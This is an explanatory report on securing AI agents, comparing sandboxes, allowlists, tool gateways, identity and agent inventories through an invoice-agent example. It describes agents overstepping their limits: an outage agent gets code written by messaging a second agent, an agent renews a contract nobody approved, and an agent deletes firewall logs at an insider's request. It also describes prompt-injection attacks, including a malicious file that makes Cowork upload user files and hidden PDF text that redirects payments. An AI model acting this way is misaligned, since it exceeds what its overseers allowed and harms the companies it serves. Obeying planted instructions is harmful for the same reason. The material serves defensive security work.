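A process sandbox uses the operating system to restrict what a program can open, change or contact. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files, limits writing to the project's folder, and blocks the network by default. Because it allows reading, this sandbox alone might not have kept the agent out of the credentials file, so the network block would have had to stop the upload. Anthropic uses stronger isolation for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, that can access only the folder the user selected.

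Limits on which files an agent can write to matter because many settings files can run commands. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, by the company's red team (staff who attack systems to find weaknesses), gives the example of the file that a terminal reads when it starts. If an attacker gets an agent to edit that file, the attacker's commands run the next time someone opens a terminal, even if the agent can't run anything. *5 Infrastructure Controls for Securing AI Agents* (Munirathnam, 2026) includes a container configuration that prevents this. The main filesystem is read-only, programs can't run from the temporary folder, and a hijacked agent can't rewrite its own instructions.

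Munirathnam recommends blocking all network connections except those to a proxy and the service that looks up internet addresses. The proxy checks each destination against an approved list and logs the request. When companies had set up such limits well, NVIDIA's team had to work through the agent itself, which made the team's attacks slower and less reliable. The team could still often obtain credentials by getting the agent to display them in the chat window, so the credentials have to stay out of the sandbox too. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this for Cowork's remote sessions, where a proxy adds the real credentials to a request after it leaves the sandbox. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, calls the approved list of destinations the strongest control against prompt injection.

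A list of approved addresses controls where an agent can send data, but not what happens to the data there. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so they were on its list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain an attacker's Anthropic key and instructions for the agent to upload the user's files using that key. Because the address was approved, the proxy let the files through to the attacker's account. Anthropic repaired this network limit by adding a credential check, in which a second proxy accepts only requests carrying the session token Anthropic issued to the agent's virtual machine.

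### Checking each action

A tool gateway sits between the agent and its tools. The agent proposes a call, and ordinary software compares the call with a policy before passing it on. Cunningham (2026), in *Agentic Zero Trust*, recommends writing these policies in a language made for the purpose, and not in the model's instructions. A policy for the invoice agent might be:

```
permit pay(supplier, account, amount) only if
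    supplier is on the approved list
    account  = the account on file for that supplier
    amount   ≤ $200
    amount + total paid today ≤ $1,000
```

Suppose hidden text in a PDF causes the agent to try to pay $190 into a new account. The amount is within the limit, but the gateway blocks the payment because the account doesn't match the one on file. The hidden text can't influence this check because the gateway never processes the PDF. A dishonest supplier whose account is on file could still submit a false invoice for $190 and get paid.

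Clinton also recommends removing dangerous actions from an agent's tools. A company that worries about losing its production database can give the agent tools that cannot delete anything. This works less well for agents that control a browser or a command line, since they may find another way to delete the database.

Limits can also get lost between the policy and the system that applies it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The company's software turns this into a general permission to send mail, and the agent sends the summary to Bob. The mail service checks the credential correctly, but the credential no longer contains the user's limit. Zhou and Zhang state the general condition as

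effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the approved policy allows

The general mail permission breaks this condition because it allows mail to Bob. Checking the agent's identity more thoroughly wouldn't bring the limit back.

A gateway can't check calls that bypass it, so some limits belong in the system that the action affects, where they apply whatever route the agent takes. For example, a payments service can enforce its own payment cap, and a database can give agents read-only accounts.

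Retries make a spending cap harder to apply. If a payment request times out, the payment may or may not have gone through. Ordinary software would resend the request with the same number, and the service would recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead make a new plan, such as splitting the payment in two or using another tool, and the new requests will look unrelated to the first. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the workflow to record the uncertain payment and treat that money as unavailable until someone establishes what happened.

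### Keeping untrusted text out of decisions

Some designs try to prevent text from choosing the action in the first place. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model reads the untrusted documents, but it has no tools and can only fill in values. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the policy before each tool call. For an invoice, the program might be:

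1. Read the supplier's name and the amount from the PDF.
2. Look up that supplier's account in the company's records.
3. Pay the amount into the account.

A hidden request for the salary file can't add a fourth step, because the program was complete before either model opened the PDF. Hidden text could still change the amount from $140 to $190. But the interpreter records that the amount came from the PDF, so the policy can require the amount to match the purchase order.

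This design reduces flexibility. If a manager asks an agent to work through a list of tasks, the agent can't plan its steps until it has read the list. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the user could approve a bounded set of actions in advance, and the agent could then select from them based on the list. They also warn that restricting the form of an answer isn't enough. If the agent accepts only "yes" or "no" from a document on whether a confidential draft is approved for release, a "yes" from the wrong source can still lead it to release the draft.

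In related research described by the survey, multi-CaMeL keeps instructions and data in separate channels when agents pass work to each other, and Fides labels information by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. LLMbda has computer-checked proofs of limits on how protected inputs can affect outputs, but the proofs apply only to its own model of an agent. In practice, protection depends on accurate labels and sensible rules for exceptions.

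Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is simpler and needs no special interpreter. It lets an agent have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. The invoice agent has all three, since it reads suppliers' PDFs, sees the company's accounts and makes payments. It would be little use without the PDFs or the accounts, so the practical choice is to let it prepare payments for a person to release. Clinton proposes a similar default for email, where an agent that reads the web can write drafts but can't send them outside the company by itself.

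Splitting the invoice agent into one that reads and one that pays is less safe than it looks, because the first can pass an attacker's text to the second. Anthropic warns against trusting a sub-agent's output more than raw tool results just because it came from inside the system. The rule also doesn't cover an agent that reads only trusted material and mistakenly deletes records.

### Why a valid login does not settle a request

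Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, express the limits of identity in two formulas, where ⇏ means "does not imply":

AuthN(A) ⇏ AuthZ(A, α, res, c, P)

Delegate(U, A, κ) ⇏ AuthZ(q)

In the first formula, A is the agent, α the action, res the resource, c the circumstances and P the policy. An agent can be authenticated without having permission for a particular action. In the second, a user U has given the agent a capability κ, but that doesn't establish that request q is permitted. One counterexample proves each formula. The invoice agent can present a valid certificate and a genuine delegation from the clerk, then ask to pay a supplier that the company removed from its list that morning.

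Security engineers have long known this. The paper's newer proposal is that each request should carry its own zero-knowledge proof, a form of cryptographic evidence that keeps the agent's private details hidden. A complete proof would belong to the agent making the request, refer to that exact request and the current circumstances, and show that the request satisfies the policy. If the proof didn't refer to the exact request, an agent could get a proof for a $20 payment and use it for a $20,000 one.

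The working prototype expresses the agent, its plan and a fixed policy as 531 arithmetic constraints. Over 20 runs, producing a proof took about 352 milliseconds on average and checking one took about 309, including the time to start the software. Those delays are acceptable for an occasional payment, but they would add up for an agent that makes several requests a second. One proof could cover a whole plan, but then the agent would have more opportunity to depart from the plan after approval.

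The prototype doesn't yet tie a proof to the circumstances of the request, and a hijacked agent could produce a valid proof for any harmful request that the policy allows. The prototype also can't guarantee that the agent carries out the request it proved, because the proof is made before the action. Something still has to check the action itself, which supports the case for enforcement. But every proof includes the agent's identifier, so the paper supports only the claim that identity is insufficient, not that companies can do without it.

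### Human approval

Human approval is a form of enforcement when software holds an action until a person decides. It can catch problems that no written rule covers, such as an invoice agent signing a contract. But Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of the requests they saw and paid less attention to each one as the requests piled up, a problem known as approval fatigue. Docker's *How to Secure AI Agents* (2026) likewise describes developers learning to click "allow" by reflex.

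Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The rare harmful request is dangerous because it looks like the rest. Experienced users in Anthropic's data let requests through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole instead of each step, which requires enough skill to notice when something has gone wrong. An office worker may be unable to judge a terminal command. In the credentials exercise, the attacker had already fooled the person giving approval.

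One remedy is to ask developers for permission less often. Adding the sandbox to Claude Code reduced permission requests by 84%. Anthropic has also built an "auto mode", in which a model approves the safer commands. The model fails to block about 17% of overeager actions (things nobody asked the agent to do) and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 commands are overeager. Auto mode would stop about 8 of them and miss about 2, while also blocking

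0.4% × 9,990 ≈ 40

harmless ones. About five in six of the blocked commands would be false alarms. That is much less work than reviewing 10,000 commands, but 2 would still get through, so Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox.

People's attention is best saved for rare decisions that are hard to reverse. Clinton wants human review of destructive actions when an agent has read untrusted material. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping the tool calls that belong to one decision, and asking the person again only when the agent needs more access than they have already approved. For this to work, a clerk who approves a payment needs to see the actual account and amount, not the agent's summary.

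### Who puts containment first

Docker makes the clearest recommendation for enforcement first, advising companies to start with isolation, then control access to tools, and formalise identity as agents go into production. Docker, which sells sandboxes, calls isolation the change with the most impact and the least friction. NHIMG, an identity security group, also says sandboxing should come first, but it compares sandboxing with provenance (records of where software came from), not agent identity.

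NVIDIA's red team has less to gain from the order it proposes, although it mentions the company's own sandbox. It first recommends letting only specific, authenticated users talk to an agent. Sandboxes come second and network limits third. The team had found agents that held individual users' credentials and would take instructions from anyone on the internal network. A company can authenticate an agent's users without giving the agent its own identity. Munirathnam, who draws on NVIDIA's findings, also begins with authenticating users, then has the agent exchange each user's token for a narrower one.

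The SecurityInfoWatch trade article *AI Agent Security Reaches a Turning Point* cites three sources to conclude that the controls that consistently matter are those that limit what an agent can do while it runs, rather than those that screen its words or verify its identity. Its author, Shreyans Mehta, is the technology chief of Cequence, which sells a gateway for agents, and one of the three sources is Cequence's own work.

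The second source is Cunningham's paper. Cequence's *Dr. Zero Trust and Anthropic agree* (2026) calls it independent research, but also says the paper names Cequence as the reference implementation in five sections. Cunningham argues that identity and authorization can't show whether an agent is doing its assigned job, but the paper's first recommendation is a registry of agents, and its second is cryptographic identity, which it calls "the prerequisite on which all other Agentic ZT controls depend".

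The third source is Anthropic, which has published a guide and an account of containing Claude. *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the guide, lists identity, access and sandboxing among the topics in the guide's workflow. *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Pomerium, says that the guide puts identity first because other controls depend on it, and that it treats dividing up the network as only a backstop. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critical post, also lists unique identities first among the workflow's practices.

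Anthropic's account of containing Claude recommends containment first, but the comparison is with steering the model's behaviour, not with identity. It leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user. The sources agree that identity isn't enough and that companies need limits on running agents, but they don't show that companies should build those limits before identity.

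### What a sandbox cannot reach

Someone who favours identity first can point out that a sandbox protects only what surrounds the agent. If the invoice agent has a valid token for the payments service, and that service is on the approved list, the agent can make a harmful payment without leaving its sandbox. Pomerium's summary raises the related problem that an attacker who reaches the edge of a network can go further if the services on the other side accept any caller.

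The payments service can stop some of this with a cap on every payment, but, as with the ten agents that shared a key, it can't set different limits for agents it can't tell apart. How far this objection goes depends on the control. Zhou and Zhang divide the mechanisms in their survey into four families: writing policies, identity and delegation, checks on actions and resources, and control of information flow. Sorting some of them by what they have to recognise gives a more detailed answer:

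| Control | Example in the survey | What it has to recognise | Does it need to know which agent is acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confining a process | AgentBound, for MCP servers | The process | No |
| Checking tool calls | Progent | The tool and its arguments | Only if agents have different rules |
| Tracking information | CaMeL and Fides | Where each value came from | Not for tracking alone |
| Limiting a task's budget | Bounded Agents | The session and what it has used | Not if one session covers the task |
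| Controlling contact between agents | SAGA | The agents on both sides | Yes |
| Withdrawing delegated access | VERA | Who delegated to whom | Yes |

How soon a company needs to give its agents identities depends on what they can access. An agent with no outside credentials may need little more than a sandbox. An agent that can move money urgently needs separate permissions, and the company may need to issue identities almost at once.

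Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic whose limits held in an unexpected situation. The agent helped respond to outages. It could read logs, write to Slack (a workplace chat service) and draft documents, but it couldn't change code. In November 2025 Anthropic gave it a newer model and changed nothing else. During an outage, the agent worked out the cause and used Slack to ask a second agent, which could write code, to prepare a fix. Its permission to send messages had let it use another agent's abilities. A person still reviewed the fix before it reached production.

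## The case for starting with an inventory and building controls together

Anthropic's outage agent could get code written by messaging a second agent that had write access. A reviewer who looked at either agent's permissions alone would have missed this. Someone might have noticed the route before an outage revealed it if they had an inventory of what each agent could do and which agents it could contact.

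People who favour starting with an inventory argue that a company can't choose sensibly between identity and enforcement until it knows which agents it has and how much harm each could do. They say it should then strengthen both together, beginning with the most dangerous agents, and widen an agent's access only as the controls around it improve. A maintained inventory of agents is called an agent registry. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports near-universal agreement among practitioners that companies need a registry showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. But the practitioners were discussing how to explain what agents do, so their agreement supports having a registry more than starting with one.

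### OpenAI's checklist

The August 2026 guide from OpenAI ends with a checklist for security chiefs who have to decide which agents are ready for production or wider use. It has seven items, which would apply to the invoice agent roughly as follows:

1. Know your agents. The company records the agent's owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Pilots go on the list too.
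2. Prioritise by potential impact. The security team estimates what the agent could affect, which actions it could complete without anyone else deciding, and how hard those would be to reverse.
3. Set a gate for expansion. Before the agent gets more access, the team writes down how it could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions (here, suppliers' PDFs) and which actions need approval.
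4. Keep authority scoped to the task. The agent gets only the access and time it needs, with an independent check before it sends money, changes records or contacts customers.
5. Test the safeguards realistically. The team hides an instruction in a test invoice, sees whether the payments service blocks the result, and checks that staff can stop the agent or revoke its access.
6. Reassess after meaningful changes. If an update gives a read-only connector the ability to write, somebody reviews the agent again.
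7. Plan for intervention. Staff can see who authorized an important action, what the agent did and what changed, and they can stop unsafe work.

The ranking in the second item uses blast radius. OpenAI distinguishes this from the reachable surface, which is everything the agent can access, do or contact. An agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies may reach many sensitive records. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the records by then, and the data could still leak by other routes.

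A related measure is the maximum completed effect, the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before somebody or something independent has to make another decision. It can be much larger than the limit on a single action. The invoice agent's policy allowed $200 per payment and $1,000 a day. If the daily limit resets automatically and nobody looks at the payments until the accounts close after 30 days, the agent could wrongly pay out

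30 × $1,000 = $30,000

and the company should rank it by that figure. A weekly review would cut it to $7,000 without any change to the agent.

Blast radius leaves out how likely the harm is. An agent that can delete a large database but reads only internal records might rank above one that can leak a smaller database and reads email from strangers, although the second is easier to attack. Material that can influence an agent first appears in the checklist's third item, when the company is considering more access. It would make sense to record that material in the inventory from the start.

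None of the seven checklist items tells the company to issue identities. The body of the guide says agents "must have identities that are distinct" so that the company can observe their actions and enforce their boundaries, and it advises against shared and long-lived credentials. Elsewhere OpenAI recommends an inventory for every kind of deployment, but has teams use workload identities to inform access decisions "as deployments mature". Monitoring comes once agents have identifiers. So the guide suggests that the inventory can come before the full identity system. But a team with ten agents sharing one key could not carry out the fourth item properly and would struggle with the seventh. A security chief who read only the checklist page could easily underestimate the identity work it requires.

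The guide recommends combining controls because no single layer can establish that an action is safe. Instructions may improve the model's judgment, and a sandbox may contain its code, but only the payments service can apply the company's payment rules at the point where money leaves. OpenAI also warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can drive staff towards agents the company controls less. An identity system that takes months to approve each new agent could therefore make the inventory less complete.

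### The six agencies' guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. Its advice on identity is stricter. It recommends that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates, and that agents use mutual TLS whenever they call each other or a service.

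The company should also keep a trusted registry that ties each identity to an authorized role, and periodically compare it with the agents that are running. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. The registry can therefore be used to block an agent, whereas OpenAI's inventory only helps managers decide what to do about one. If an employee set up an unapproved agent with a new key, a company that follows the agencies' advice would refuse the agent's first request, while a company with only an inventory would learn about the agent when somebody next updated the list.

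The refusal works only if the agent presents itself as an agent. If the employee gives the agent their own password, the company's systems treat it as the employee and let it in. A registry therefore needs a way to find agents that use people's accounts, and banning the practice isn't enough to find them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend phased deployment, in which a company starts an agent on low-risk tasks with little access, then adds access and independence as evaluations support it, or takes them away after failures. The invoice agent might go through three stages:

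| What the agent may do | Identity | Enforcement | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read old invoices and draft accounting entries | Its own read-only account | Sandbox with no outside network access | Its drafts match the entries that staff made |
| Prepare payments for a clerk to release | Short-lived token naming the agent and the clerk | The payments service requires a clerk's release | Hidden instructions in test invoices don't get past the checks |
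| Pay known suppliers up to $200 | New proof of identity for each payment | Payment caps, approved accounts and a tested way to stop the agent | Regular review before any further access |

In the first stage, a plain account may be enough because a mistaken draft does little damage. By the third stage, either a stolen token or a hijacked agent with a valid token could cost money, so protecting against only one would leave an obvious gap. This is the best argument for building the controls together.

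The agencies would probably not approve of the third stage yet. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and suggest that companies consider simpler solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. Phased deployment also assumes that agents start with little access. An agent that has been paying suppliers with an administrator's key for a year has skipped the early stages, and taking access away from a tool that people rely on is harder than never granting it.

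One of the guidance's hypothetical cases shows why the agencies want controls to overlap. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider who doesn't belong to the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. A check on the requester's authority or narrower write permissions could have stopped this. Keeping the logs where the agent couldn't write to them would have saved the evidence. Each measure could fail, though. For example, an attacker might use an IT employee's account, or a later update might widen the agent's permissions.

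An appendix to the guidance lists cyber security prerequisites that companies should consider before they bring in agents. Under "Design" it lists strong authentication, sandboxed infrastructure, least privilege and credentials that expire when a job is complete. Under "Development" it lists threat modelling and tested incident response plans. The appendix doesn't rank these items, so the fact that strong authentication is the first bullet doesn't mean identity should come first. The appendix doesn't mention an inventory, and the main text treats the registry as part of identity management. The guidance is good support for building controls together, but weak support for making the inventory a separate first step.

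### OWASP's list and the responses to CAISI

OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list had more than 100 contributors, and OWASP (2025) calls it a clear starting point for reducing the risks of agents. Its third entry is identity and privilege abuse, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, connect with leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope.

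Other entries on the list also concern identity, such as forged messages between agents. But a poisoned memory or a hidden prompt that replaces an agent's goal can change its behaviour even when its credentials are perfect. The list covers ten kinds of risk, and its numbering isn't a schedule for building controls, so a company shouldn't conclude that identity should be its third project because identity abuse is third on the list.

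Two design principles that precede the ten entries, which WorkOS identifies as least agency and strong observability, have more to do with sequence. According to Aikido, a security company, least agency means granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. That is close to the agencies' advice to start with limited work. Strong observability depends on telling agents apart, as the example of ten agents sharing one key showed. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a vendor's explanation of the identity entry, describes true least privilege as impossible without a distinct, governed identity. That is true of permissions granted through a login system, but a sandbox can limit an agent that has no identity of its own.

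*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) covers the broader inquiry by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted implementation guidance, shared information and standards from the government. These views are compatible with any of the proposed orders.

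The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an independent reading of more than 80 substantive filings in the same inquiry, reports that respondents most often recommended combining least privilege, isolation and governance of running agents. It calls agent identity "its own sub-debate". These enforcement controls therefore seem to have had broader support than identity, though the respondents who recommended them wouldn't necessarily build them first.

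### Recommended orders compared

Readers can easily mistake the order in which a document presents actions for the order in which to take them. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a general framework for managing AI risks, states that its actions are not a checklist or "necessarily an ordered set of steps". Few guides to agent security include such a note, so it helps to distinguish an order that a source states from one that readers infer.

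Several other sources begin with a list of agents. In *Accenture's playbook for securing the agentic enterprise*, Blass (2026) interviews Greg Callegari of the consulting firm Accenture, who calls discovery "step one". The next steps are a switch for cutting off an agent's access and a standard way of building agents that registers each new one in the company's identity system. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) places agent governance between days 90 and 180 of its defensive roadmap and starts it with an inventory. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), written for small and medium-sized companies, lists an agent register first in its minimal governance set and rules out shared service accounts for agents in production.

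| Source | First step | Place of identity | Place of enforcement | Is the order stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Find agents, assign owners, assess impact | Required in the body, but not a checklist item | Fourth item, with tests in the fifth | The first step is stated; the rest is inferred from layout |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Low-risk tasks with limited access | A design requirement, and a prerequisite | Beside identity among the prerequisites | Stated for tasks and access, not for controls |
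| Blass | Discover agents | Third, when new agents are registered | Second, as a way to cut off access | Discovery is stated; the rest is mostly inferred |
| *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* | Inventory agents and tools | No separate place in the agent step | After owners, as limits on tools and data | The phase has dates; the order within it is inferred |
| *The Integrator Advantage* | Agent register | No shared accounts in production | Permissions in mid-list, kill switch last | Inferred from layout |
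| NIST's August post | Review existing identity systems | First | Sandboxes among the recommendations | The first step is stated |
| NHIMG | Establish the agent's identity | First | Authorization second; testing and monitoring tools last | Stated |
| Docker | Isolate agents | Formalised as agents enter production | First | Stated |

NHIMG's order and Docker's compare different things. NHIMG puts identity ahead of tools that test agents or watch for odd behaviour, because a company that detects a problem still has to know whose access to cancel, but it doesn't rank identity against sandboxes. Commercial interest matters for discovery too, since the interview with Callegari appeared on the website of Okta, which sells a discovery tool. Neither OpenAI nor the six agencies compare companies that followed different orders, so their advice rests on reasoning and experience.

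### Whether an inventory is identity under another name

An inventory needs a way to tell one agent from another, so someone who favors starting with identity could say that the inventory is the first stage of an identity system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classes identity infrastructure as foundational and describes identity management as the basis for its four other governance practices. Callegari's plan also ends with every new agent in the identity system.

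Every row in the inventory needs a label, as the objection says, but the label can be as simple as "invoice agent, finance server, owned by the accounts manager". The company could list ten agents this way while all ten still shared one API key, and the payments service would continue to treat them as one principal. Writing the list requires names and perhaps a few weeks of asking around and searching for keys. It can be done without authentication, which is the most laborious part of what identity-first advocates recommend.

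The difference shrinks once the company uses the list for more than planning. To compare the registry with running agents, it has to match each process to a row. To refuse unlisted agents, it has to authenticate the listed ones, or an attacker could use a listed name. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also calls for identifiers that distinguish individual instances, so that investigators can attribute an action to one of several identical agents. One row per deployment can't distinguish instances if a deployment starts hundreds of short-lived copies. An inventory for planning can therefore come before identity, but the registry that the six agencies describe already includes much of what an identity system provides.

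### A team that can fund one project

Advice to build several controls together does little for a team that has the resources for only one. *The Integrator Advantage* lists 14 components in its "minimal" set, from a business owner to a kill switch. According to the Technology Policy Institute, the trade association ACT told CAISI not to write guidance that assumes everyone has the capacity of the largest technology companies, because it could shut out small developers.

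One reply is that a small team can combine controls on a few agents instead of extending one control to all of them. Suppose a company has ten agents with separate keys and is considering five controls for each: shorter-lived credentials, a sandbox, network limits, caps on actions and a tested way to stop the agent. That makes 50 pieces of work, and the team can afford ten. Suppose also that each control removes 30% of whatever possible harm remains. Giving every agent the same control removes 30% of the total. Giving two agents all five removes

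1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

of the harm those two could do. If they account for 70% of the company's total, this removes about 58% of it, nearly twice as much as a single control everywhere. But if all ten agents are equally dangerous, the two account for only 20%, and the team removes about 17%. Concentrating on two agents is better only if they account for more than about 36% of the possible harm, and the team needs the inventory and ranking to find out.

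The percentages are invented, and real controls don't all cost the same or work independently. An identity system has a large initial cost but can serve every agent, which is a reason to use it widely once it exists. Each extra control on an agent also helps less than the one before. Under the example's assumptions, the fifth removes only about 7% of the harm the agent could originally have done, so the team might do better to move to the next agent after two or three controls.

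An inventory also blocks nothing while the team compiles it. If the search takes six weeks, an agent found in the last week will have run for the first five with no new controls. The company can reduce this risk by setting a time limit on the search and applying simple general rules at once, such as blocking uploads to unknown addresses.

The ranking can also show where a single project would reduce the risk from many agents. For example, ten agents might tie for first because they share a key to the company's main system. Giving each agent its own key and permissions would limit the damage any of them could do, so identity should probably be the first project. If the top-ranked agent is instead a coding agent that can run any command on a server full of customer data, a sandbox would reduce the danger sooner than a better certificate.

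## Which failures each control prevents

Which control a company needs most depends on how its agents are likely to cause harm. Five kinds of failure cover most of what an agent's owner has to worry about:

- Stolen credential: a thief copies a genuine agent's key or token and uses it from somewhere else.
- Impostor agent: a program passes itself off as an agent without having that agent's credential, because the service doesn't check properly.
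- Misled agent: a genuine agent follows instructions that someone planted in material it reads.
- Misjudged task: a genuine agent does something its principal didn't want, with no attacker involved.
- Growing authority: as agents pass work to each other, one of them ends up able to do more than anyone intended.

The table matches these failures against four controls. Distinct identity means each agent has its own name and credential, and services check them. Task-limited authorization restricts the credential to what the current task needs. A sandbox with network limits confines the agent's own process. A limit at the affected resource is a rule that the payments service, database or booking system applies to the requests it receives.

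"Prevents" means that the harmful action fails if the control works as designed. "Reduces" means that harm becomes less likely or smaller.

| Failure | Distinct identity | Task-limited authorization | Sandbox with network limits | Limit at the affected resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Prevents if using it requires the agent's private key; otherwise reduces | Reduces | Reduces, but only before the theft | Prevents if only known network addresses may connect; otherwise reduces |
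| Impostor agent | Prevents | Reduces | Little effect | Reduces |
| Misled agent | Helps the investigation | Reduces | Reduces | Prevents what its rules forbid |
| Misjudged task | Helps the investigation | Prevents if the limits describe the task | Reduces | Prevents what its rules forbid |
| Growing authority | Reduces | Prevents if every step narrows the authority | Reduces if it controls which agents can communicate | Reduces |

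### Thieves and impostors

Giving the invoice agent its own API key limits what a thief can do with a copy of the key, but the thief can still use it. A copied credential is useless only if it is tied to a private key that the thief hasn't also taken.

Task limits make a stolen credential less useful. A token that can read one batch of invoices until noon is of little use to a thief who finds it in the evening. A sandbox may stop a hijacked agent from sending its key to a stranger, but it can't stop a thief from using a copy of the key on another computer. The service that receives the thief's request can still reject it for coming from an unfamiliar address, while a payment cap would only limit the loss.

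An impostor might call itself "invoice-agent" to a service that checks only the name. Requiring a certificate stops this. Without that check, the impostor gets the same task limits and payment caps as the real agent, so it can do as much harm as the real agent could. The real agent's sandbox doesn't restrict a program running elsewhere, although an office-wide network rule might block an unapproved program that an employee started in the office.

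### Genuine agents

Identity checks don't stop an agent that someone has misled, but a good record helps afterwards. OpenAI wants responders to see the attempt, the policy decision and the effect together, so they can distinguish blocked unsafe attempts from actual harm.

Task limits reduce the harm from planted text but don't prevent it, because the attacker can choose an action within them. If the agent may pay suppliers up to $200, the attacker can plant an instruction to pay $190. An agent that misjudges its task isn't trying to stay within the limits, and it usually errs by going beyond the job. A limit that describes the job accurately can therefore prevent the mistake, but a vague one can't. For both failures, a rule at the payments service blocks a payment to an unknown account regardless of why the agent requested it.

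A sandbox can keep a coding agent from mistakenly deleting files outside its project, but it has to let an invoice agent reach the payments service.

Growing authority is harder to picture. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) calls it privilege accumulation and gives the example of one agent with access to email and another with access to financial systems. An agent that can impersonate both has everything. Suppose that payments above $200 need a confirmation from the clerk's email account. The payment agent can request $400 but can't confirm it, and the email agent can confirm but can't request. An agent with the combined permissions,

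{request payments} ∪ {send the clerk's email},

can do both, and the company's second check disappears.

Narrowing the authority at every handover would prevent this, because permissions could never accumulate. Distinct identities stop one agent from using another's key-bound token, but they don't stop an authorization server from issuing a token that is too broad. The payments service could require someone else to confirm each large payment. That works only if the service can distinguish an agent's confirmation from one made by the clerk whose account the agent used.

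### The subscription renewal

OpenAI's invoice agent, which renews a document-signing subscription so that its work can continue, belongs in the row for misjudged tasks. Suppose the subscription costs $180 a month and the renewal lasts 12 months. The company might check the following:

1. The credential is genuine, and the invoice agent is the one using it.
2. A clerk has delegated payments to the agent.
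3. The vendor is on the approved list, and the account matches the one on file.
4. The payment of $180 is below the $200 limit and fits within the daily total.
5. The network rules let the agent contact the vendor, because it sends documents there for signature.

All five checks pass, and the company now has a contract worth

12 × $180 = $2,160

that nobody with the power to sign contracts agreed to. The payment limit didn't fail, because it measures single payments and the agent made only one. Lowering it to $150 would have stopped this renewal, but it would also have stopped ordinary invoices for $160, and a subscription costing $140 would still have got through.

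The company has to turn "process the invoices" into a more exact rule before a computer can check whether the renewal was part of the agent's task. One such rule is "pay invoices that match a purchase order approved by a member of staff". The renewal has no purchase order, so the payments service sends it to a person. Some legitimate bills, such as electricity, may not have one either, and the clerk would have to release those by hand.

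Under this rule, the payment step stops when it gets an unfamiliar request, as conventional software would. The agent can still read letters and choose its own tools in other steps.

The rule also has to be in the right place. If the vendor already has the company's card details, the agent might renew the subscription on the vendor's website without sending a request to the payments service. The affected resource would then be the vendor account, where the company should give the agent a role that can send documents but can't change the subscription. This is easy to miss because "limit at the affected resource" seems to refer to the bank.

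In this row, distinct identity only helps with the investigation. The company can see from the log that the agent renewed the subscription while working for a particular clerk on a task called "process invoices". That helps establish that the clerk didn't order the renewal, but the company still has to deal with the contract.

### Real incidents

Five public incidents fall into the first four rows of the table. None clearly shows authority growing between agents.

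| Incident | Kind of failure | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Stolen credential | Thieves took data from hundreds of organisations |
| Vercel, April 2026 | Stolen credential with very broad access | An attacker read stored settings of some customers |
| Moltbook, early 2026 | Exposed credentials and possible impostors | Keys for 1.5 million agent accounts were open to strangers |
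| EchoLeak, 2025 | Misled agent | No known harm to customers |
| Gym booking, reported August 2026 | Misjudged task | One person lost a place on a waiting list |

### Stolen tokens at Drift and Vercel

Drift is a chatbot made by Salesloft that businesses put on their websites. It used OAuth tokens to connect to customers' records in Salesforce, a sales and support system. Salesloft said in a statement reported by SecurityWeek that attackers had entered its code-repository account between March and June 2025. They later reached Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens.

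Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that thieves exported data from many companies from 8 August until at least 18 August. The thieves mainly wanted more credentials, and searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. The investigators found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, which had accepted genuine tokens used by the thieves.

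The theft did not require manipulating the chatbot and would have worked the same way against ordinary software. A sandbox around the chatbot could not have affected requests the thieves sent from their own servers.

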